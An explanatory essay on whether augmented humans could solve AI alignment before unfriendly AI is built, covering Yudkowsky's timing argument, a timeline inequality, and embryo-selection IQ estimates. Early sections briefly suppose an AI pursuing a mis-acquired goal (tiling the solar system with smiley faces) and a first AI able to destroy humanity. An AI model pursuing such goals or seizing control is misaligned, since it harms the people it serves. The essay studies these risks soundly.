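# Could cognitively augmented humans build Friendly AI before unfriendly AI arrives?

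## Friendly AI, augmented humans and the question of which comes first

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence, possibly far smarter than any human, whose goals are reliably good for humanity. The term is old, and most researchers now say "aligned superintelligence" instead. Unfriendly AI is an equally powerful system whose goals are not good for humanity, though its builders usually mean no harm. Cognitive augmentation means raising a person's thinking ability by biological or technical means, beyond what ordinary education does. Nobody has yet worked out how to build Friendly AI, but some people hope augmented humans could do so before anyone builds the unfriendly kind. The main objection is that there may not be enough time. Someone has to develop the methods, and the augmented people then have to grow up and learn the field, while AI developers elsewhere are unlikely to wait for them.

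### What makes an AI Friendly

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses it for AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition had to hold however far such a system improved beyond the human level, so a safeguard that works only while the AI is fairly unintelligent, or only while it believes something false, does not count.

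An AI can end up with the wrong goal even if its builders mean well. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because these satisfy the goal it actually acquired. Yudkowsky worried less about terrorists writing an AI than about gifted, well-meaning researchers with venture capital. He thought the researchers were far more likely to get there first, and that their good intentions would not change the result.

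Many who work on the problem hold that building Friendly AI takes everything that building unfriendly AI takes, plus further work. Both kinds of system must be extremely intelligent, so the builders of either have to solve the problem of intelligence. The builders of Friendly AI must also keep its goal stable while the system rewrites itself, choose a goal worth pursuing, and specify that goal so that its pursuit does not wipe out the human species. Yudkowsky in 2004 called this last task the hard part. A careless developer can skip this extra work, try things until a few of them work, and combine them into a system that improves itself without anyone understanding why it works. Cheaper computing makes such trial and error easier every year, but Yudkowsky thinks it does not help with the extra work.

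The amount of additional work is much less certain, and Yudkowsky's own estimate of it rose. In 2001 he expected even an all-out project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would be only slightly slower than a careless one. The exception was a world with so much computing power that developers could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that left it out would win. By 2004 he was describing Friendliness as much harder than the rest of the AI. In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he went further and argued that the most powerful AI techniques of the day, including neural networks, might be basically unsuited to Friendly AI, so that its builders would have to redo decades of research. The leading AI systems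 of 2026 are neural networks. If he was right, a careful developer has much more work to do than a careless one, but he based his argument on the nature of the techniques and had no measurements.

The order of arrival matters most if there is what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which the first AI to pass some threshold of ability could destroy humanity if it were unfriendly, or prevent any hostile rival from arising if it were Friendly. The outcome would then depend on which kind passed the threshold first. If AI instead improves slowly and no single system can do catastrophic damage, a majority of Friendly systems might hold the others in check, and a late start would be less serious. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in ability were more likely, though he admitted in Bostrom and Cirkovic that he could not calculate this. On his assumptions, the deadline for augmented researchers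 is the date when ordinary developers would first build unfriendly AI if nothing stopped them.

### Strong and modest augmentation

Strong augmentation produces people clearly more able than the ablest humans who have lived. Modest augmentation leaves people within the existing range of human ability, however much they gain. Other writers draw the line by the size of the gain. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on the dangers of human intelligence amplification (HIA, another name for augmentation), counts an increase of 30 or 50 IQ points as strong, enough to take an average person to genius or a genius to the world-class level. A rise from 100 to 150 would be modest in the sense used here, because roughly one person in 2,300 already scores that high.

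IQ is only a rough scale for such comparisons. Psychologists set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points, so a score of 130 is two SDs above the average. The score ranks a person's performance on tasks such as vocabulary, reasoning and short-term memory against that of other people of the same age, so a person who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person who scores 100. Scores are informative because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky called the correlations between the tests, and with outcomes such as lifetime income, solid, but said that interpreting them as *g* was controversial. The tests largely do not measure originality and persistence, which a research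 career also needs.

The IQ scale stops being reliable at about the level where strong augmentation would begin. Test publishers calibrate scores on a sample of the general population, which contains very few extreme scorers. For the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test for adults, the publisher used about 2,200 people. If scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the numbers of extreme scorers are as follows.

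| IQ | SDs above average | Share of people above this score | Expected number in a sample of 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.07 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0006 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion | practically none |

Above an IQ of somewhere between 145 and 160, testers have too few people to calibrate on, so they extrapolate higher scores from the bell curve. Demographers estimate that a little over 100 billion humans have ever been born. If the curve held that far out, which nobody can check, the ablest of them would have an IQ near 200. A forecast of people with an IQ of 200 or 250 is therefore best read as a forecast of people at least as able as anyone so far.

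Researchers have proposed several routes to augmentation. In embryo selection, parents using in vitro fertilisation choose which embryo to implant by comparing polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Iterated selection would repeat that choice over several generations of cells in the laboratory before a child is born. Genome editing would change the relevant variants directly, in an embryo or in the cells that give rise to one. Gene therapy or drugs might improve the brains of adults. Brain-computer interfaces connect the brain to a machine through electrodes and might one day add to the brain's abilities. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer, where engineers could speed it up or modify it.

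Nobody has yet produced a strongly augmented person by any of these routes, so estimates of what each could achieve are rough. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey by an advocate of the field, includes a summary table whose figures the author says are made up. Any method that starts from an embryo has a further drawback for this purpose, because the resulting person would have to grow up before doing any research.

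### Three questions about augmented people and AI

Discussions of augmentation and AI often run together three questions that have different answers.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* argues that augmented people could not keep pace with a superintelligence. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for stopping AI development. They compare the idea to building a cyborg horse to compete with the Model T. An engineer might in principle make one as fast as a racing car, but not before racing cars exist, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car. They are equally doubtful about brain-computer interfaces, because a screen already delivers words about as fast as a brain can digest them. To do better, an implant would have to connect in just the right way with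 a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are still far from decoding how a brain stores them. Even if such an implant worked, an AI could do the same thing thousands of times faster.

This answer rests on the view that humans differ little from one another in intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited volume that the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. An augmented person might exceed the human range and still be far from the top of the scale of intelligence. Whole brain emulation fits this argument less well, because an emulated mind would share the advantages of computer hardware. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind might well keep up, but only if somebody had scanned and emulated a brain in time.

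Augmented humans might be able to build Friendly AI even if they could not keep pace with a superintelligence, because they would need to solve a difficult design problem and build the system before any superintelligence existed. Whether they could finish in time depends on when the augmentation methods will work, how long the augmented people take to become experts, when others would build unfriendly AI, and how much a small group can do against all the other AI developers in the world. The time-lag argument, which is the full form of the objection from timing, applies to this question.

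If governments enforced a halt to the development of more powerful AI for years or decades, augmented people would have more time to build Friendly AI. Their success would then depend mostly on whether the halt held and whether greater intelligence was enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might be. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that the problem does not look unsolvable to them, but that present-day humans are not intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that they have one. On this view, smarter people would be better both at having ideas and at telling when they were wrong. *HIA and X-risk part 1 (2025)*, a companion essay on the benefits of amplification, describes Yudkowsky's hope as a plan for very smart people to solve alignment after others have delayed the arrival of human-level AI. The essay calls that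 delay unstable. If so, augmented researchers would have more time than they would without a halt, but it would still be limited.

Answering no to the first two questions and yes to the third is consistent, and is roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's position. They favour augmentation but deny that it can substitute for a halt. The dispute here is about the race against other developers and how a halt would affect it. Hardly anyone in the debate believes that biological humans, augmented or not, could compete with a finished superintelligence.

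### From Good to Yudkowsky

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace worries about AI and human survival back to the first years of computing. The race's urgency comes from an idea of the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the phrase for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. Good was hopeful about the prospect and opened the paper by declaring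 that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added later, almost in passing, that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

While Good wrote about machines, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also considered other routes to greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that computers might become superhumanly intelligent, as might large networks of computers together with their users. People might also do so through very close links with computers or through biological improvement of the brain. He called the approach that starts from humans intelligence amplification, and judged it probably much easier than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building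 on them should be easier than first working out what a mind is and then constructing one. Vinge used the term very broadly. Most of his proposed projects concerned networks and interfaces, such as chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he conceded that he could not show it. One reader of his draft warned that amplified people would form a sinister elite. Vinge observed that humans have evolved to be competitive over millions of years, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

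Nobody in this early literature had much confidence in halting AI development. Vinge expected that a ban would only ensure that someone else built AI first. In 2001 Yudkowsky made a similar argument about relinquishment, the proposal that humanity give up dangerous technologies altogether. He argued that computing power would keep growing and bring AI within reach of non-compliant states, then of factions, and finally of a lone programmer in a basement. He later changed his mind considerably and supported a halt.

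In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Samantha Atkins, a reader, objected that this was still a rescue from outside, an alien gift to fix what humanity could not, and asked why humanity should not "itself recursively self-improve". Yudkowsky answered that the AI would give humanity time to grow up, and that since its programmers and donors were human, one could fairly call the result a case of humanity solving its own problems. He added that there was perhaps a better way, but this one still seemed pretty good. The exchange was about dignity and responsibility, and neither of them discussed timing. Yudkowsky addressed timing in 2008, when he granted that augmented people would make Friendly AI easier to build but doubted that anyone could arrange for them to come first.

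## The time-lag argument, premise by premise

The fullest written version of the time-lag argument is a section called "AI versus human intelligence enhancement", in the draft chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Only a short paragraph on the natural order of the two technologies remains in the volume that Bostrom and Cirkovic published two years later. Yudkowsky recalls in the draft that he considered both augmentation and AI at the start of his career. He chose AI mainly because he did not expect techniques for producing smarter-than-human people to arrive soon enough to affect the development of self-improving AI.

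He did not number his reasons. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Methods of augmentation powerful enough to matter will arrive late.
2. Biology, regulators and the evolved design of the brain will all slow those methods down.
3. An augmented person will still need years to learn the field.
4. Building an AI takes less knowledge than upgrading a human brain does.
5. Somebody will therefore probably build an AI before augmented people can build a Friendly one.

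### Why augmentation would be slow

Yudkowsky considered only strong augmentation, since a technique that raises an average person's IQ to 140 produces no one more capable than the researchers already available. This restriction makes it much more plausible that useful methods will come late, because a drug that slightly improves attention could arrive at any time but would not count.

He briefly raised the fear that regulatory agencies might not approve experiments on humans. He offered no evidence, though the fear is reasonable. In 2006 an AI researcher needed nobody's permission to run a program. Even if regulators approved every experiment, a scientist who alters an embryo would have to wait years to learn the result and would be responsible for a child if it went wrong, whereas a developer can delete a failed program and start again.

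The draft adds that each part of the brain evolved to work within narrow limits set by the other parts, and that natural selection did not favor brains that people could easily modify. Yudkowsky's example was that a change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. He therefore worried about the sanity of augmented people as well as the time needed to produce them.

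Some of his later remarks support the opposite view. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview, Yudkowsky argued that small changes to the brains of human ancestors must have kept bringing meaningful benefits, because a mutation with very little benefit does not spread through a whole population. He added that John von Neumann did not have a vastly larger head than anyone else. He was arguing that AI could go well beyond the human level, but if small genetic changes improved the brain so readily in the past, more of them might do so again. The comparison is imperfect, because evolution had millions of years and could discard its failures.

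The remaining delay is education. Yudkowsky wrote that even geniuses take years to learn their art, and by the ten-year rule this takes about a decade. He also saw that learning time depends on the strength of the augmentation. A stronger augmentation would shorten the learning but would be harder to develop, so the time saved may have to be spent developing the method.

### The bird and the Boeing 747

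Yudkowsky used a deliberately extreme case to argue that building AI takes less knowledge than upgrading a brain. He imagined someone who is nervous about AI and wants humans to be enhanced first. Before anyone built an AI, engineers would scan individual people into computers neuron by neuron (whole brain emulation), then gradually improve them until they were superintelligent. Yudkowsky then asked what else people would be able to do by the time they could do that.

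They would have very powerful computers. A faithful emulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking, so running it takes far more computing power than the brain has. He also expected the scanner to come from molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The same machinery could probably make a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains together.

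Scientists who could upgrade a brain emulation would also know a great deal about the brain. By the time they can scan a brain accurately enough to run the result, they will have been able to take extremely detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years, and will presumably have tried hard to understand them. Upgrading the emulation takes still more knowledge, because engineers must know what the brain's higher functions are and how each contributes to intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that by then computing power would be far beyond what an AI requires, that cognitive science probably would be too, and that somebody would already have built one.

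Yudkowsky illustrates this with an analogy to aircraft. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is difficult, but it is easier than enlarging a living bird by stages until it is the size of a 747 and flies as well as one, without killing it on the way. He did not rule this out, but he thought that engineers would build the 747 first and could then, metaphorically, have the 747 upgrade the bird.

Yudkowsky uses the analogy to answer Vinge's hope that starting from humans would be easier. He argues that engineers who know only that a bird somehow flies cannot enlarge whatever makes it fly. They have to understand flight first, and once they do, they can build an aircraft.

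The upload case has two weak points. First, Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that ordinary progress in imaging, such as better electron microscopy, might be enough for a scan. If so, emulation could arrive without nanotechnology and the enormous computers he expected it to bring. Second, engineers would not have to upgrade the emulated mind. They could emulate an able researcher and run the emulation faster than life, or run many copies of it, without knowing how the researcher thinks. This plan mostly avoids his argument from knowledge, though his argument from computing power still applies.

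### Whether the analogy carries over to embryo selection

Embryo selection needs no theory of how the brain works. To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA of many people with their test results or years of schooling and find the variants associated with higher values. They can do this without knowing what each variant does inside a neuron. Farmers bred better animals in much the same way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

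The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks this approach could produce an intelligence far beyond any in history. In *Another species, an evolution beyond man* (2013), he argued that this could be done by combining in one person genetic variants already found in the human population. He pointed out that this would not surprise a breeder, because selection experiments on plants and animals have moved population averages by many SDs, and in corn by about 30.

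A simple model shows why there is so much room above the current human range. Suppose that *n* places in the genome affect a trait, that their effects are equal, independent and add up, and that the favourable version at each place is as common as the other. Each person has two copies of each place and so can carry up to 2*n* favourable versions. The average is *n*, with an SD of √(*n*/2). A person with all 2*n* would therefore be *n* above the average, or √(2*n*) SDs. If *n* is 1,000, that is about 45 SDs on the genetic part of the trait. By comparison, the most able human so far would be fewer than seven SDs above the average if the bell curve held at the extremes.

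The figure of 45 SDs is not a forecast, because real effects are unequal, some variants interact, and researchers have found only some of the variants and estimated their effects imprecisely. The brain's evolved design also matters again at the far end of the range, since nobody knows whether a brain with so many unusual settings at once would work. Similarly, many chickens bred to grow several times faster than their ancestors have leg and heart problems.

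The analogy therefore applies to some methods much more than to others. It is strongest against upgraded emulations and brain implants meant to add to thought itself, because their designers have to know how thinking works. Genome editing is an intermediate case, because an editor has to distinguish the variants that affect ability from those merely inherited alongside them, but doesn't have to know how they affect it. The analogy has very little force against embryo selection.

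AI developers have turned out not to need much theory either. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its answers score better, which is more like breeding than aircraft design. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* compares AI with flight through a debate in which a character called Shorty argues that the key variables for AI seem to be size and training time. When the essay appeared, the largest network was about a thousandth the size of the human brain. Events have mostly supported Shorty's view. The leading systems of 2026 were trained on a very large scale, and their developers can explain only parts of what happens inside them.

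This makes the deadline more pressing but does not refute Yudkowsky, who had always allowed that careless developers might build an AI by trial and error. It also changes the comparison with embryo selection. Neither training a network nor selecting embryos requires a theory of intelligence, so the remaining difference is speed. Developers can train a large network in months, while a selected embryo takes about twenty years to become an adult. By Yudkowsky's standard, the selected people would still need a theory once they started work. He wrote in Bostrom and Cirkovic that the builders of a Friendly AI must understand intelligence so well that no mystery is left in it.

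### The argument as an inequality

The first four premises are about what is slow and what is hard, and the conclusion is about what comes first. Going from one to the other takes numbers, which the 2006 draft does not have. Augmented people can build Friendly AI in time only if

*M* + (*A* + *E* − *O*) + *R* < *D*

Here *M* is the number of years until a working method of strong augmentation exists. *A* is the time the augmented person takes to grow up, which is zero if the method works on adults. *E* is the time needed to become an expert, and *O* is the overlap between *A* and *E*, since a gifted child can start learning mathematics long before adulthood. *R* is the time these experts then need to finish a Friendly AI, and *D* is the number of years from now to the deadline.

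Suppose, using round numbers only for illustration, that a strong form of embryo selection starts working in 10 years. The children take 18 years to grow up and 10 years to become experts, with five of those 10 years coming before adulthood. They then need 10 years of research. The total is 10 + (18 + 10 − 5) + 10, or 43 years, so a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2069. It would succeed only if nobody built an unfriendly AI before then.

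Some of these terms can shrink much more than others. If the method worked today, the total would fall to 33 years. If the augmented people were also able enough to finish the research in one year instead of ten, it would fall to 24. Greater intelligence can shorten the research and perhaps the training, but it does little to shorten childhood. So a method that worked on adults would be much more useful here than an equally powerful one that started from embryos.

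Whether 43 years is too long depends on the deadline, which Yudkowsky did not claim to know. He told Horgan that nobody has a graph of progress towards an AI capable of strong self-improvement, so nobody can know whether it is near or far. He said the proper response to such ignorance is a wide range of possible dates, but a wide range does not by itself support the time-lag argument. If the deadline were equally likely to fall in any of the next 100 years, the people in the example would have a 57 per cent chance of finishing first. Over a 50-year range, their chance would be 14 per cent. In 2006 a reasonable person could have held either view. Since then, the argument's strength has changed mainly with estimates of *D*.

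The deadline also depends on the fastest careless developer. In a discussion published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky said that a handful of well-coordinated projects could not prevent somebody else from building a fatal AI three months or two years later. If he is right, caution among the leading developers would lengthen *D* by at most a couple of years, far too little time for a newborn to grow up and contribute to the research.

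Changing one side of the inequality takes more agreement than changing the other. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky distinguished local strategies, which one group can carry out with enough talent and money, from majoritarian strategies, which need most of a legislature or most of the world's countries. Speeding up augmentation is a local strategy that reduces *M*. Slowing down AI is a majoritarian one, and he thought giving up a technology altogether tends to require everybody's agreement, which he considered impossible to get. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

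Meanwhile, cheaper computing brings the deadline closer. Yudkowsky joked in the same chapter about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Over the 43 years of the example, it would drop by about 29 points, or nearly two SDs. The rate is invented, but the number of people able to build a dangerous AI would still increase while the augmented children grew up.

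### The case against waiting

Yudkowsky concluded that work on Friendly AI should start straight away, and this conclusion does not depend on his being right about the dates. Some people hoped to leave Friendly AI alone while others worked on augmentation, because they thought augmented people would solve the problem better. He rejected this plan because it fails catastrophically if augmentation takes longer than AI. Starting straight away loses comparatively little if augmentation turns out to be quick.

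| | Augmented people arrive in time | Augmented people arrive too late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for them | They start on Friendly AI with little earlier work to build on | Nobody is ready, and the first AI is unfriendly |
| Work on Friendly AI now | They inherit the earlier work, or discard it | Ordinary researchers have some chance of success |

In each column the lower cell looks at least as good as the upper one. Yudkowsky wrote that deliberately not working on Friendly AI might help in a small region of possibility, but would be irrelevant or harmful in a large one. He also wrote that people who wanted augmented humans to get there first would probably have to work hard to speed up the technology, and would find it difficult to persuade him to slow down. He did not ask anyone to stop working on augmentation.

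The table leaves out the possibility that work on Friendly AI brings unfriendly AI closer. Careless developers can use a discovery made for Friendly AI if somebody publishes or leaks it. A serious attempt to build a superintelligence may also provoke rivals into starting their own. And people trying to build a Friendly AI might produce an unfriendly one by mistake. In any of these cases, working now could move augmented people from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

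We can calculate how large this effect must be to reverse the advice. Let *p* be the chance that augmented people arrive in time if everyone else waits, *s* the chance that they then succeed, and *q* the chance that ordinary researchers succeed if the augmented people are late. Let *h* be the amount by which working now lowers *p*. The chance of success is *ps* if everyone else waits and (*p* − *h*)*s* + (1 − *p* + *h*)*q* if they work now. Working now gives the higher chance whenever (1 − *p* + *h*)*q* is greater than *hs*.

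Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *s* is 50 per cent and *q* is 5 per cent. Waiting then gives a 10 per cent chance of success. Working now gives 14 per cent if it does not affect the deadline, and remains the better choice unless it lowers *p* by about nine percentage points or more. If *q* is only 1 per cent, however, lowering *p* by less than two points is enough to make waiting better. The case against waiting therefore depends on how likely ordinary researchers are to succeed, which is what advocates of augmentation tend to be most pessimistic about. In 2008 Yudkowsky still wrote that "mere fallible humans" might succeed. By 2025, when he and Soares described the problem, he had much less faith in unaugmented researchers. A reader who shares that view has less reason to accept his earlier advice.

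The size of *h* is harder to judge, but some evidence suggests it was not zero. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have exaggerated, and he was describing the effect of Yudkowsky's advocacy more than of any technical result. But advocacy is hard to separate from technical work, because a researcher who wants colleagues and money for Friendly AI has to persuade people that very powerful AI is possible. Yudkowsky recognised the danger from published results. When Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, he described a secret project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, where people could study parts of the problem without their publications bringing the end of the world closer.

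Another difficulty is that the probabilities are linked. If AI is very hard to build, the deadline is later, but Friendly AI is even harder to build. Augmentation researchers get the extra time without facing a harder problem, because the difficulty of augmenting humans doesn't depend on the difficulty of AI. This is a reason to put more resources into augmentation than the table suggests. It is a poor reason to put nothing into Friendly AI, because if AI proves easy, the augmented people will come too late.

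The same objection from timing can be turned against Friendly AI itself, because a developer who stops to work on safety may lose to one who does not. Yudkowsky replied in a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that people who raise this objection can vividly imagine a rival beating them, but not a mistake of their own that kills six billion people. This may be true of some of them, but it describes their psychology and does not answer the objection about speed. Yudkowsky himself told Horgan eight years later that forecasting facts by psychoanalysing people never works. His better answer is that the goal is Friendly AI, so a developer who wins the race with an unfriendly one has gained nothing. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, was not convinced, and told him in 2008 that solving Friendliness completely before building a powerful AI was a risky strategy in practice.

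The value of early work also depends on who uses it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making some random AI project safe by showing it results 30 years later, when it was about to destroy the world. The project would need to have worked with great care from the beginning. This lowers *q*, because ordinary researchers who solved part of the problem might find no developer able to use the solution. But augmented people who set out to build a Friendly AI would work with that care from the beginning. The earlier work would shorten *R* for them, so it is worth more if they are coming.

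### His uncertainty and his later remarks

Yudkowsky said he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmentation. He wrote in his 2006 draft that there were many conceivable ways to augment a human, and that one of them might be easier and safer than AI and also powerful enough to matter, in which case he might change jobs. He said he made these arguments to challenge people who took the advantages of augmentation for granted.

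The same pages contain an early form of the claim that augmented people would have to beat every other researcher. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if such people "showed up and built a Friendly AI before anyone else got the chance". The 2008 printed chapter applies the condition to builders of any kind, requiring that someone get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

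He gave a more practical reason in a 2008 online discussion, saying that humanity was not attentive enough to support enhancement projects while computing power kept growing steadily under Moore's law. In an interview published in 2011, he still thought that self-improving AI was the best way to secure humanity's future. In 2016 he gave Horgan an early version of the comparison between a cyborg horse and a car, to explain why a merger of humans and machines was unlikely to produce the first superhuman intelligence. In the same interview, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

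His view of the alternatives later changed more than his view of the timing. The title of his podcast interview with Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, would have surprised readers of the 2006 draft (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's). When an interviewer asked him in 2023 what the world should do with a pause in AI development, he said he hoped for human intelligence enhancement but doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people.

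## How long each method takes to produce an augmented adult

The inequality begins with *M*, the years until a method of strong augmentation works, and *A*, the years the augmented person takes to grow up. For any method that starts from an embryo, *A* is about twenty years, counting the pregnancy. Even if such a method had been ready at the end of 2026, its first adults would not start research until the end of 2046. Methods that augment adults avoid this wait, but much less evidence supports them.

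The gain has to be very large. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an If Anyone Builds It web page meant to recruit biologists and funders, expresses hope for people "one or two steps beyond Einstein". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that promotes human genetic engineering. In his survey of the field, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he says he wants many people who are 7 standard deviations above the average, which a bell curve predicts for about one person in a trillion. That would be an IQ of 205, slightly above the likely level of the most intelligent human so far. He would not aim higher, because each further change to the process that creates humans adds risk.

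### Algernon's law

Benson-Tilsen starts from an obstacle called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. Under this law, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change would not have helped people leave more descendants. If intelligence is an advantage when all else is equal, then anything that raises it must either have some other drawback or have been out of evolution's reach. A simple chemical change that makes everybody much cleverer without drawbacks is therefore unlikely, because evolution would probably have made it already.

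The law has several exceptions, and each method of strong augmentation relies on at least one of them. Some drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous for people who often went hungry, but it would do almost no harm to a well-fed person. People may also accept a drawback that natural selection works against, such as having fewer children. Engineers can use technologies that never evolved, such as metal wires and radio. Finally, new harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so everyone carries many variants that slightly impair the brain.

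The exception to the law that matters for embryo selection is weak natural selection, because a breeder could gather useful variants in one person much faster than evolution does. The law is a stronger argument against drugs, which Benson-Tilsen dismisses, along with AI assistants, as too weak for this purpose.

### What choosing one embryo can add

Clinics already offer embryo selection, so its effect is easier to estimate than that of any other method. Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow for a few days. A laboratory then reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and computes a polygenic score, and the parents implant the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

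gain = *m* × *S* × *r*

Here *m* is the expected maximum, in SDs, of *n* random draws from a bell curve, where *n* is the number of embryos. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. *S* is the SD of IQ among siblings. Only about half of the population's variance in IQ occurs within families, so *S* is about 15/√2, or 10.6 points. The accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the score and adult IQ, and *r*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains.

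Estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection have differed widely. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) simulated the choice for 10 million couples. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses the results, gives an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five, the number a typical round of IVF produces.

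Nearly all of the difference comes from *r*. Shulman and Bostrom asked what selection might do once geneticists had found the relevant variants, which they had not done in 2014. They used an SD of 7.5 points among the embryos and assumed that parents could identify the best one. In the formula, 7.5 is 10.6 × 0.71, which corresponds to a score that explains half of the variance in IQ. Karavani and colleagues tested an existing score on 919 young Greek men, found that it explained 4.3 per cent of the variance, and built simulated embryos from the men's DNA. Their *r* is therefore 0.21, the square root of 0.043, which is less than a third of the value Shulman and Bostrom assumed. With five embryos, the formula gives 1.16 × 10.6 × 0.21, or 2.6 points.

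Predictors have improved a good deal since then. The forum post *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* describes the most thoroughly validated one, which belongs to Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. Herasight's researchers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a British research database, and found that it explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in scores on a short reasoning test.

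Parents need a score that predicts differences between siblings, because all their embryos are siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score can predict well among strangers partly by identifying families or ethnic groups who do well for social reasons, which doesn't help a couple choose between their embryos. Within families, the accuracy of Herasight's predictor fell from 0.41 to 0.36. The researchers then adjusted for the unreliability of the test, which has only 13 questions, because a predictor can predict real ability better than it predicts a noisy measurement of it. When they combined the adjusted result with data from a smaller sample of American children, the accuracy was about 0.45.

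The table shows the expected gain at all three levels of accuracy.

| Embryos | Expected maximum (SDs) | Score of 2019 (*r* = 0.21) | Predictor on sale in 2025–26 (*r* = 0.45) | Assumption of 2014 (*r* = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7 | 15 | 24 |

Critics and enthusiasts now roughly agree on how much embryo selection can raise IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, and *How to Make Superbabies*, which favours going much further, both estimate a gain of 6 points from ten embryos. The critical essay adds that when a person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two scores differ by 8 points on average.

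Individual results vary by much more than the average gain. Karavani and colleagues worked out a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance, close to what Herasight reports. The chosen child's expected IQ was about 106, but the 95 per cent range ran from 88 to 125, and the child had about a one in four chance of scoring below 100. Similarly, Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the best score for height became the tallest adult in only a quarter of the large families examined.

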